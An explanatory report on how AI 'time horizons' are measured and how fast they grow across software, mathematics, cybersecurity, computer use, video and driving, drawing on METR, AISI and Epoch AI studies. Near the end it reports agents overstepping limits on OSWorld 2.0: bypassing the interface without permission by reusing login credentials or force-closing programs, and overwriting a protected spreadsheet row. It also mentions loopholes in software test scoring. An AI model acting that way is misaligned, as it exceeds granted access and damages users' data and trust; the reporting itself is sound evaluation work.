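| β | Horizon at a score of 40% | Horizon at a score of 90% | Doublings between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 minute | 6.9 hours | 8.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 minutes | 33 minutes | 4.3 |
| 1.2 | 2 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.2 |

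If the rise took a year, the doubling time would be 1.4 months, 2.8 months or 5.5 months. Real benchmarks contain tasks of many lengths, which weakens the effect, but the fallback still makes growth look too fast if the true β is higher than the assumed one.

LiveCodeBench is an example of this. Its true β is much higher than 0.6, so the fallback gave strong models such as OpenAI's o4-mini far longer horizons than the detailed results did, and the trend came out too steep. METR calculated that hard LiveCodeBench problems would have to take about 40 times as long as easy ones for the slope to match its own suite. According to Kwa's times, they take only five times as long, which implies a β of about 1.4. METR thinks a ratio of 40 is unlikely and suspects that the hard problems are also harder in ways other than taking longer.

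GPQA Diamond has the opposite problem, since β is lower for its strongest models. OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo did clearly worse on questions that take experts longer, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly did. By the arithmetic above, the fallback should make growth look too slow. But METR's write-up describes the approximate GPQA trend as steeper than the detailed one, then introduces LiveCodeBench as "the opposite" even though its approximate trend is also described as steeper. One of the two descriptions is probably a mistake. METR left out individual models with a β below 0.25, so the GPQA series omits some of the strongest systems.

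A third check compared two versions of the AIME results. The version that used only overall scores showed faster growth, and METR thinks this is probably because it lacked data for models from early 2024. The LiveCodeBench data may have a similar problem. Its earliest model is Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's models from that generation, and METR believes the larger Claude 3 Opus would have scored much better. If so, the series starts too low, which makes later progress look faster than it was.

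OSWorld's leaderboard had no breakdown by task length, so METR had to assume β. In the example above, the horizon varies only between one and two minutes, so the choice hardly matters at scores around 40%. The finding that computer-use horizons were far shorter than software horizons is therefore fairly safe, but the finding that they were growing at a similar rate is much less certain because it depends directly on the slope β, which nobody had measured. For this reason, METR put task-level results for OSWorld and WebArena at the top of its list of future experiments.

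Later work partly supports the fallback. Nguyen and Fithian tested a shared slope on METR's software suite, and it beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This is evidence that β depends more on the tasks than on the model, so it is reasonable to use one β for all the models on a benchmark. The result doesn't justify applying a β from software to another kind of task.

### When longer tasks are not harder

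The exclusion rule covers benchmarks with human times, but SWE-Lancer, a collection of freelance software jobs published by OpenAI in 2025, has prices instead. The success rate of OpenAI's o1 model was not significantly correlated with a job's price range, although price looks like a reasonable substitute for time because better-paid jobs should usually take an engineer longer. METR found this surprising, because SWE-Lancer seems to test much the same skills as other realistic software benchmarks, where longer tasks are clearly harder. It advised against calculating a horizon in dollars and suggested reporting the share of the money that a model earns, or an average score. Six months later, Kwa wrote in a note for METR that he still didn't know the cause.

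Price may be a poor guide to how long the jobs take, in which case the result is weak evidence about time horizons. Or longer jobs may not be harder for AI, which would be a serious problem for the whole approach, because these are software jobs and the method works best on software. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to time engineers on the SWE-Lancer jobs.

Evidence from a much larger set of ordinary work tasks points to the second possibility, at least outside software. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by a team at MIT, covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience in each job judged whether examples of its tasks were realistic, estimated how long the tasks take, and rated answers from 41 language models on a scale from 1 to 9. The team counted a rating of 7 or more as a success, meaning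 that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The success rate across all models and tasks was 60%.

The success rate barely fell as tasks got longer. A tenfold increase in task time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. Ten is 3.3 doublings, so β is about 0.08 per doubling, a third of METR's cut-off. The team also fitted separate curves for families of occupations. Even the steepest fell by only 0.39 per tenfold increase, or 0.12 per doubling, and about half had slopes statistically indistinguishable from zero. METR's rule would probably exclude this whole set of tasks.

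The MIT team nevertheless calculated that newer models matched the success rate of older ones on tasks twice as long after 2.7 months, or about 82 days. That doubling time is slightly shorter than the 89 days METR measured for software since 2024, but success rates improved far more slowly in the MIT data. A doubling time is the slope β divided by the rate at which the log-odds of success improve, so a shallow slope gives a short doubling time even when models improve slowly. Models in the MIT data gained about 0.36 in log-odds per year. Models on METR's suite gained about 2.5 per year, given 89 days per doubling and a β of 0.6. Starting from 50% success, a year of progress leads to 59% in the MIT data and 92% on METR's suite.

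Workers reported the MIT task times from experience, and nobody measured them. Random errors in these times make the slope look flatter than it is, which also shortens the estimated doubling time. But the errors would have to be very large to hide a slope of 0.6. Forecasters can compare two domains' doubling times only if their slopes are similar. Otherwise, a slowly improving domain can look like the fastest.

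Nguyen and Fithian write that when human time predicts AI success poorly, a single difficulty score for each task may still describe the results well. An analyst can then plot the models' estimated ability without converting it into minutes, but the resulting scale has no everyday meaning. They also suggest that a measure other than human time may suit some domains better, such as robotics.

### Which tasks become benchmarks

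All the series in the comparison except driving come from benchmarks, which METR says may overstate AI abilities for several reasons. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning as well as measurement, so developers can train models on very similar tasks. METR expects all benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same domain, even when no model has seen the answers.

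METR does not know how large the gap between benchmark and real-work horizons is, or whether it stays constant. Whether it does matters a great deal for forecasts. If real-work horizons are always a quarter of benchmark horizons, they lag by two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling. If they instead double every eight months while benchmark horizons double every four, then over two years they grow eightfold and benchmark horizons grow 64-fold, and the gap keeps widening.

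METR also thinks it plausible that researchers tend to build benchmarks for domains where they expect progress in the months after publication, which would bias any comparison towards fast-moving domains. According to Kwa's January 2026 note, METR itself mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years. A type of task on which models have made no progress for five years is unlikely to get a new benchmark, and so unlikely to appear in the table.

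The comparison leaves out most kinds of work. METR notes that the benchmarks cover almost none of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. The comparison also leaves out everyday physical work. In his January note for METR, Kwa put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

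The comparison also included too few domains where AI has short time horizons to show whether these will catch up or stall. They might catch up because developers turn their attention to them once software is going well. METR considered this gap in the evidence important because the last skills to be automated will probably determine when AI research as a whole is automated.

### Cyber tasks from 2025 to 2026

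METR's comparison covers a single point in time, but the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced AI models, has since tracked the time horizon in one domain, cybersecurity. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports results for tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It uses the 80% horizon for its headline trend and allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Under these conditions, it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes.

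In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months, at both 50% and 80% reliability. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. That raises the implied growth from 2.8 to 5.9 times a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

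Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not say whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview passed all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 passed five of the six on every attempt. With few or no failures on long tasks, there is little data on where success begins to fall, so the upper end of the estimate is very uncertain.

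The token limit makes the figures harder to interpret. AISI set the limit to keep models comparable and acknowledges that it lowers success rates. AISI also found, in larger simulated attacks on company networks, that recent models benefit disproportionately from bigger token budgets. A fixed limit may therefore hold back new models more than old ones and make the trend look slower than it is. But without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

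AISI compared its result with METR's software data and got a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024. The agreement supports both estimates, but the two domains overlap. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, and finding a flaw in a program takes many of the skills needed to write programs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence about other domains than a new series for computer use would be.

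## Mathematics: the fastest series

In METR's 2025 comparison, the time horizon for contest mathematics doubled about every three months. This figure comes from Mock AIME, a set of questions in the style of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Kwa's first, preliminary estimate for mathematics was faster, with the time horizon growing about 50-fold in one year, or doubling roughly every two months.

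### Human times inferred from an exam

Kwa, who took the AIME four times in high school, inferred the question times from the exam's limit of 180 minutes for 15 questions; METR did not time anyone. According to the comparison's appendix, he assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest and that the times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. For the 15 times to add up to 180 minutes, the shortest must be about 4.8 minutes and the longest about 23.8.

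Kwa then divided each question's time by the chance that a contestant solves it, as METR did for other benchmarks on which people often fail. He assumed a contestant who scores about 10 out of 15, roughly the top 250 in the United States, and gave this contestant a 98% chance on question 1 and a 10% chance on question 15. Question 1 therefore counts as 4.9 minutes of work and question 15 as almost four hours, which is longer than the exam.

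Those four hours are the combined time of ten contestants who spend 24 minutes each, only one of whom succeeds, whereas a four-hour task in METR's software suite takes a single person four hours. A mathematics horizon of 200 minutes is therefore weak evidence that a model can stay on track through a long piece of work.

The assumptions also determine the growth rate. Question 15 counts as 49 times as long as question 1, which is 5.6 doublings. Only 2.3 of those doublings come from the assumed spread in working time, and the other 3.3 come from the contestant's estimated chances of success. At three months per doubling, models take about 17 months to get from the level of question 1 to that of question 15. Those 17 months depend on when developers released the models and which questions the models solved, so they stay roughly the same whatever the human times are. If the exam spans fewer doublings,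 each one takes longer:

| Assumption about human times | Length of question 15 relative to question 1 | Doublings across the exam | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's assumptions | 49 times | 5.6 | 3 months |
| Tenfold spread in working time, not fivefold | 98 times | 6.6 | 2.5 months |
| Stronger contestant, with a 50% chance on question 15 | 9.8 times | 3.3 | 5.1 months |
| No adjustment for failure | 5 times | 2.3 | 7.2 months |

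METR chose a contestant who scores about 10 to match the people its other human times are based on, and it acknowledges that using top scorers would make the task times shorter. The choice is reasonable, but it makes much of the difference between a three-month and a seven-month doubling time depend on one person's estimate of how often such a contestant solves each question.

METR also found that the slope β on Mock AIME was similar for weak and strong models. This usually suggests that human time is a good measure of difficulty, but the evidence is weaker here because Kwa derived the human times partly from the difficulty of the questions.

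### Why checkable mathematics moved fast

Contest mathematics problems are checkable, meaning a program can score the results quickly. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and METR put the chance of a lucky guess at one in a thousand. Such answers suit reinforcement learning because a developer can have a model attempt a problem many times, reward the attempts that reach the right number, and repeat this on thousands of other problems. The model needs only text, not images, a web browser or a software environment. It also has few ways to earn the reward without solving the problem, whereas the tests that score software tasks often have loopholes.

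Easy problems can also help train a model for harder ones. *h1*, a paper on training language models to reason for longer, linked simple problems into chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones. It rewarded the model only for the final result and lengthened the chains during training. Training on chains of sixth-grade problems improved the model's accuracy on competition problems, including the AIME. This made training data for long reasoning easy to produce, at least in a subject with plenty of short problems whose answers are known.

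Kwa did not take models' rapid progress in mathematics as a sign of general ability. When he first compared domains in 2025, he guessed that models were good at absorbing information from a long context but bad at acting coherently. He thought most work needs the kind of agency that computer-use benchmarks test, which might explain why AI systems could not yet do the average one-hour task in the real world.

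Board games are an older example of the same problem. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an article on why horizons have not led to more automation, the economist Tamay Besiroglu uses the example of chess, where a similar analysis would have given the AI systems of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR points out that engines became superhuman at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016.

Recent models also differ in what they are best at. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index, which combines results from many benchmarks. On the software index it scored 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) documents that Anthropic's models have tended to be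 stronger in software than in mathematics. The differences are small, and Astra also leads the overall index, so the two abilities are clearly related, but a forecaster can't assume that they grow at the same rate.

### From exam questions to research problems

Contest problems soon became too easy to measure the best models. In 2025 Epoch AI found that publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or lower for difficulty, on a scale where that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems were rated 7 to 9. GPT-5's success rate on problems rated 6 or 7 was above 67%, and it solved each of them at least once in four attempts, so its failures on these problems came from unreliability. Some experimental models solved the first five of the six IMO problems.

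The IMO result can't be converted directly into a time horizon. Contestants are allowed an average of 90 minutes per problem, but many of them fail the harder ones, so a model that solves five out of six doesn't necessarily have an 80% horizon of at least 90 minutes. Calculating a horizon would require times from people who succeed, or at least an adjustment for failure like the one Kwa made for the AIME.

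By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had declared the usual kind of reasoning benchmark obsolete. These benchmarks use text-only questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer within several hours. Designers now have to give up at least one of these features, for instance by choosing questions that no human can answer yet.

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of unpublished problems by expert mathematicians, is harder than earlier benchmarks but still easy to grade, because a model submits its answer as a short program and a computer checks the result. In July 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of the set, with three of 48 problems solved (6.3%), according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). GPT-5 Pro solved six problems (13%) in the run described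 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Astra then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

The last two scores are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the June 2026 update corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would mean it had solved about 60% of the sound problems. The real gain was still large, but probably smaller than the jump from 38% to 97.6%.

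OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which is a reason to doubt its scores. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. The difference was not statistically significant, but cheating would produce a difference in the opposite direction.

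Tier 4 does not give a time horizon because the human times are too vague. Epoch AI estimates only that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest ones several days. If every Tier 4 problem took eight hours and β were 0.6, the value METR assumes when it has only overall scores, a rise from 6.3% to 97.6% would take the horizon from 21 minutes to about 580 hours, or three and a half working months. That is almost 11 doublings in 14 months, or one about every six weeks. With a β of 1.4, about what Kwa's times imply for competitive programming, the same scores give fewer than five doublings, or one every three months. Both calculations are hypothetical, and a 580-hour horizon on a test of eight-hour problems would mean very little.

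Since July 2025, nobody appears to have published a mathematics horizon based on timed attempts by skilled people, as METR's software horizons mostly are. The closest is the 2026 study of Project Euler puzzles, which test programming as well as mathematics. METR listed FrontierMath as a possible future experiment in 2025, when the best models still failed most of its problems. Timing mathematicians on those problems now would help date earlier progress, but it would not give a reliable horizon for Astra, because Astra fails almost none of them.

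### Problems that nobody has solved

Problems with no known solution are the next step up in difficulty. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues them, listed 652 as unsolved in August 2026. Some claims that AI has solved Erdős problems have been wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open ones, but it had only found solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasts this with ten results that OpenAI announced for Astra in August 2026. Bloom called these "big news", although none had been peer reviewed.

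For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom chose 68 open problems that he considered significant and difficult. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs. A model gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

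Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, it solved five problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. It solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and two others in only one of three attempts each. On most of the remaining problems, 172 attempts produced no solution.

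The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding the proof. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof was 18 pages and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtain such results, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better models rather than more attempts or bigger budgets.

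Open problems have no human completion time, so results on them can't extend the horizon series. These results can show whether AI contributes something new at a known cost, which may be more useful to a forecaster than another exam score. There are also signs that mathematicians are using AI in their everyday work. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

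### Mathematics as an anchor for AI research

Some parts of AI research resemble mathematics in that results can be checked directly. A researcher who derives a formula for updating a model's weights can check it numerically, and one who designs a faster algorithm can run it against the old one. Epoch AI's May article cites two tests of this kind. AlgoTune measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs, and PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve a language model after its initial training. Both give numerical scores that can exceed human performance, so developers can train on similar tasks much as they do on contest problems.

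Checking takes more time and computation in these cases than on the AIME. An attempt at a contest problem only requires generating text, but testing a training method means training a model, and the result may vary from run to run. Horizons on machine-learning tasks also seem to grow more slowly than those in mathematics. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a forum post covering models from June 2023 to February 2026, found a doubling time of about five months. A language model estimated how long the tasks take people, so the comparison with three months for mathematics is only suggestive.

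Other parts of AI research are judgment tasks, which need expert assessment or slow feedback. Someone has to decide which question is worth the computing power, whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug, and when to abandon an approach. In the Erdős test, Bloom made the equivalent decisions before any model started. He chose precisely stated problems with definite answers whose solutions would matter to other mathematicians, whereas an AI research team rarely starts with such a list.

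A forecast based on the mathematics trend would have AI reaching any threshold in three-quarters of the time implied by a four-month doubling time, given the same starting horizon. This assumes that progress speeds up as much on judgment tasks as on checkable ones, which can't be tested with the mathematics series because it contains no judgment tasks. The starting horizon is also a problem because the last usable mathematics horizons date from 2025, and the best models have since become too capable for the questions used to estimate those horizons.

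## Computer use, video and driving: the slower or less measurable series

Computer use, video and driving did worst relative to software in METR's 2025 comparison of domains. Time horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than for software, but they grew about as fast. Time horizons for driving grew slowly, and METR could not calculate a meaningful one for video.

### Short tasks on a desktop

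OSWorld, a benchmark that XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024, gives an AI system a virtual Linux computer and an instruction such as "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The system controls the mouse and keyboard by writing Python code. When it finishes, a script checks only the final state of the machine. Abhyankar and colleagues, cited in Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, found that most tasks can be done in fewer than ten clicks, text entries or keyboard commands. About 8% are impossible by design, and the system should report that they are. WebArena sets similar tasks on reproducible versions of everyday websites.

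The human times come from *OSWorld* (2024), which tested computer science students who had never seen the tasks or the applications. They took a median of 112 seconds per task and succeeded on 72% of tasks, compared with 35 seconds and 88% on WebArena. Some tasks took them 15 minutes or more, and Epoch AI suspects that they spent much of that time learning unfamiliar programs such as the image editor GIMP. A practised user would be faster, so horizons calculated from these times are probably too long.

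The best system at launch completed 12% of the tasks, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page. The lab's researchers examined 550 failed attempts and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them, often when the plan was right. METR suggested that poor tools for actions such as clicking might explain why computer-use horizons were so short. But it noted that horizons were just as short on WebArena, where systems could read the structure of a web page as text.

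### Why a fifty-fold gap means a two-year delay

If two domains have the same doubling time, the ratio between their horizons and the delay between them both stay constant. At four months per doubling, METR's 50-fold gap therefore meant a steady delay of about two years. The difference in minutes would still grow. After two years at this pace, horizons of 100 minutes and 2 minutes would become about 107 hours and 2 hours, so on a linear chart the lagging domain would appear to fall further behind even though the delay had not changed.

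The delay grows if computer use has a longer doubling time. If that time is five months instead of four, the delay grows by a month with each doubling. METR assumed the slope β for OSWorld, so it could not rule out a difference of that size.

### Whether computer use caught up

Shortly after METR published its first time-horizon paper in 2025, the best OSWorld score was 42.5%, and Epoch AI expected scores above 85% by the end of that year. The best verified score in December 2025 was only 72.6%, from a system that made ten attempts at each task, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an AI company's copy of the official results. The first verified score above 85% came in July 2026.

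The table shows verified results for individual models that had no separate tool for running code. The last column converts these results into rough time horizons, assuming that every task is 155 seconds long (the human median adjusted for failures) and that β is 0.6, the value METR usually uses when it has only overall scores.

| Date of result | Model | Success rate | Rough 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
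| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% | 2 minutes |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 5 minutes |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8 minutes |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | 21 minutes |

The rough horizon doubled 3.4 times in a year, or once every three and a half months. That is close to the pace for software tasks, but the test measures it poorly. According to Epoch AI, about 10% of the tasks have serious errors, another 10% or so depend on live websites, and XLANG Lab changed about 10% of the instructions in the months after its major revision of July 2025. Scores also depend on how many steps a system may take. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100, a larger gain than some models show over a year. The students' 72% is also a poor benchmark for human ability, because they were new to the software and did the older version of the tasks.

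The longest horizon in the table is also far longer than most OSWorld tasks, but a harder test gives a way to check it. *OSWorld 2.0*, which XLANG Lab and its collaborators published in June 2026, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the system has to file a travel expense claim using account codes from a policy document, receipts from an inbox, charges from a bank website and the employee number from an old report. A new email may change the requirements while it works. Claude Opus 4.7 took 493 steps and submitted the claim with errors, earning 76% of the available marks.

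Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score under the official settings, 20.6%, counting only tasks on which it passed every checkpoint (about 27 per task). It scored 83.5% on the original OSWorld. METR noted in 2025 that two benchmarks from one domain give a rough estimate of β, though they may differ in more than task length. Opus 4.8's log-odds of success fell from 1.62 on tasks of about 155 seconds to −1.35 on tasks of about 96 minutes. That is a fall of 2.97 over 5.2 doublings in task length, or a β of 0.57, close to the 0.6 that METR assumed. The curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 19 minutes.

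Nobody appears to have published a newer computer-use horizon than METR's from 2025, so this estimate is the best available substitute. It suggests that computer use kept pace with software but did not catch up. METR put the best software horizon at 16 hours or more in May 2026, at least 50 times the 19 minutes estimated for computer use, which is the same ratio as in March 2025. The delay also looks similar. METR's software horizon passed 19 minutes between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024, which puts computer use between one and a half and just over three years behind.

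Results since June are higher but harder to compare. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but this is a partial score, the average share of marks earned per task. A system that passed 20 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 74% without completing any task. According to the tracker Steel.dev, OpenAI also ran only the offline tasks and simulated response delays. Astra's figure is more fairly compared with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, although that comes from the full set of tasks.

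Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% of the marks and completed 41.7% of the tasks. Its run used modified tasks and grading, so the 41.7% is not directly comparable with the 20.6% either. Taken at face value, it would put the horizon at about an hour on the curve above. That might mean computer use is closing the gap with software, but METR can't measure software horizons beyond 16 hours, so there is no reliable software figure to compare it with.

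### Where the time-horizon curve fits badly

The curve through two benchmarks doesn't show an awkward pattern within the newer one. *OSWorld 2.0* reports completion rates by how long the tasks take people. Two annotators estimated each task's length by choosing a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes, and the researchers combined the midpoints.

| Human time | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
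|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20% | 24% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate barely falls over the first three rows, then drops sharply. The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look, because a system with a 5% chance on each task would fail all 17 about 42% of the time. Surprisingly, the models fail at least three-quarters of even the tasks at the top of the table, which people finish in under 45 minutes.

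The researchers attribute this to demands that have little to do with task length. In one short task, a promotional pop-up moves around a hotel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but a system that works from screenshots clicks where the button was several seconds earlier. Of the tasks that people finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the models, and 44% were hard. The researchers conclude that the trend Kwa and colleagues found in software tasks applies only partly to computer use. The 19-minute horizon therefore summarizes the average across two tests fairly well, but it doesn't reliably predict whether a system can do any particular 19-minute job.

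Opus 4.8 used about $72 of computing per attempt, or about $350 per completed task at a 20.6% success rate. A METR contractor, at $50 to $100 an hour, would cost $80 to $160 for 1.6 hours of work.

### Why longer videos are barely harder

METR excluded the video benchmark Video-MME from its main analysis because success rates fell too little as clips got longer. One possible reason is that the relevant part of a long clip may last only a few seconds. METR tested this on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions with notes on how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. It ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on all of them and compared the model's success with the length of the relevant segments.

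The success rate still had almost no relationship with the length of the relevant footage. Each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by 0.87 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. The model scored 48.7% overall, and near 50% a change of one percentage point is about 0.04 in log-odds, so β is about 0.035. Even the steep end of the interval gives a β of only about 0.08, a third of METR's cut-off.

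A horizon calculated from such a flat curve would be absurd, because a gain of 0.3 in log-odds would multiply it by almost 400. The same gain lengthens a horizon on METR's software suite by about 40%.

METR's explanation is that a question about a video often refers to several moments in it but has about the same number of parts whether the clip runs for five minutes or fifty. Writing a longer program usually means making more decisions, and each is a chance to fail. Other benchmarks show the same pattern. On LongVideoBench, whose clips run from 8 seconds to an hour, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored only 10% lower on the longest group than on the shortest, and systems usually did worse on clips of 8 to 15 seconds than on those of 15 to 60 seconds.

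The length of a video is also a poor measure of human effort, since a person can skip to the relevant scene. Human working time might predict difficulty better, but METR could not find such times for any of these benchmarks. Until someone measures them, the percentage score is the best record of progress in video. It shows that models could already answer most questions about hour-long clips by 2025, but forecasters can't use it to extrapolate a time horizon in minutes.

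### From distance driven to a time horizon

Driving has no fixed set of tasks, so METR estimated a time horizon from road data. It used Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with data from two apps used by owners of Teslas with Full Self-Driving software. The site reports the average distance between disengagements. METR dropped software versions with few recorded miles, weighted city and highway miles equally, and converted distance into time using assumed speeds.

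Because METR assumed a constant risk of disengagement, the chance of driving for a time t without one depends only on k, the average time between disengagements:

chance of success = e^(−t/k)

A version that averages two hours between disengagements would have a 50% horizon of 83 minutes (0.69 × 2 hours), an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, and a 99% horizon of just over one minute. The constant risk determines the shape of the curve, so no slope β is needed.

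Tesla's driving horizon doubled about every 20 months, compared with every four months for software. A car that averages two hours between disengagements would need to raise that average to about 100 hours, a 50-fold increase, to complete 99% of one-hour trips without help. At Tesla's rate, this would take more than nine years, whereas the computer-use horizon grew 50-fold in about two.

The 20-month figure is a weak basis for conclusions about driving in general. METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The series therefore follows Tesla's software, while the other series follow the best system available. Drivers may also use the software only where they trust it. If they try harder roads as it improves, the measured distance grows more slowly than the software's ability. METR's estimate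 covers versions released up to mid-2025, so it can't show whether later ones improved faster.

### Whether AI research can go around a slow domain

Slow AI progress in a domain delays AI research only if researchers depend on that domain and have no other way to do the same work. Training a language model doesn't require driving, and watching videos matters mainly to teams that build video models. Computer use is more likely to cause a delay because researchers work at computers all day, but they can also do many mouse-based tasks with a terminal command or a short script.

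Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that scripts can replace much of the clicking in another 30%. For example, a model can fill the blank cells in a spreadsheet with a few lines of Python instead of by hand. Some models used scripts without being told to. Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded a Python package for editing spreadsheets, although its set-up included no tool for running code.

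Access to code helped a lot when models were bad at clicking. In August 2025, CoACT-1, a system that could write and run code, scored 60.8% on the verified leaderboard, against 43.9% for the best model that could not. A year later, the best results were 90.2% with code and 86.0% without, according to Yutori. Systems like CoACT-1 also differ from a plain model in other ways, so code may not explain the whole lead. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) applies the same idea to OSWorld 2.0 by letting one part of the system click and type while another runs shell commands on the same machine.

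Two models differed in how often they rerouted this way on OSWorld 2.0, which has longer tasks and was designed to measure use of the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 relied mainly on code and direct changes to files in 77 of the 108 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 did so in only 15. They completed almost the same share of tasks, 13% and 14%, but GPT-5.5 generated about a quarter as much text. Avoiding the interface therefore made little difference to the overall completion rate, and it didn't help with the tasks that both models failed.

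Working through files and commands instead of the graphical interface fails when the result has to be right inside a particular application. In a purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row. When asked for an animated slide, it produced a series of uneditable images. AI research has fewer of these problems than office work because research code and experiment settings are mostly plain text. A laboratory can also rebuild its own tools so that a command returns a dashboard's numbers.

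The researchers counted 27 tasks in which GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface without permission and 45 in which Opus 4.7 did, for instance by reusing login credentials or forcibly closing programs. They classed this as unsafe. A laboratory that wants its agents to avoid web forms would have to give them an approved alternative.

Reading plots is a harder test of the argument, because plots are made to be looked at. If the agent ran the experiment, it has the numbers behind the plot, so it can calculate when the error stopped falling, or whether two training runs differ by more than random variation, without seeing the plot. But it has to know which calculation to run. Researchers often look at a plot to find something they weren't expecting, such as a sudden spike or a second cluster of points, and automatic checks catch only the patterns that somebody thought to include.

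Plots in other people's papers are even harder, since the numbers may not be public. The closest case in OSWorld 2.0 is a task that involves rebuilding a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. The model read the dimensions, wrote a script to construct the part and scored 35%. Most of the holes were right, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter. Reading a trend from a chart requires much less precision.

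Vision doesn't seem to be a special barrier for the strongest models. On the 45 tasks that need visual or spatial precision, GPT-5.5 earned 51% of the marks, compared with 49.5% across all tasks, and completed 11% of the tasks, compared with 13%. Opus 4.7 earned fewer marks on the visual tasks, 44% compared with 49%, but completed about the same share. Weak vision would hinder research on image and video generation more than research on language models, because somebody has to look at the output to judge its quality.

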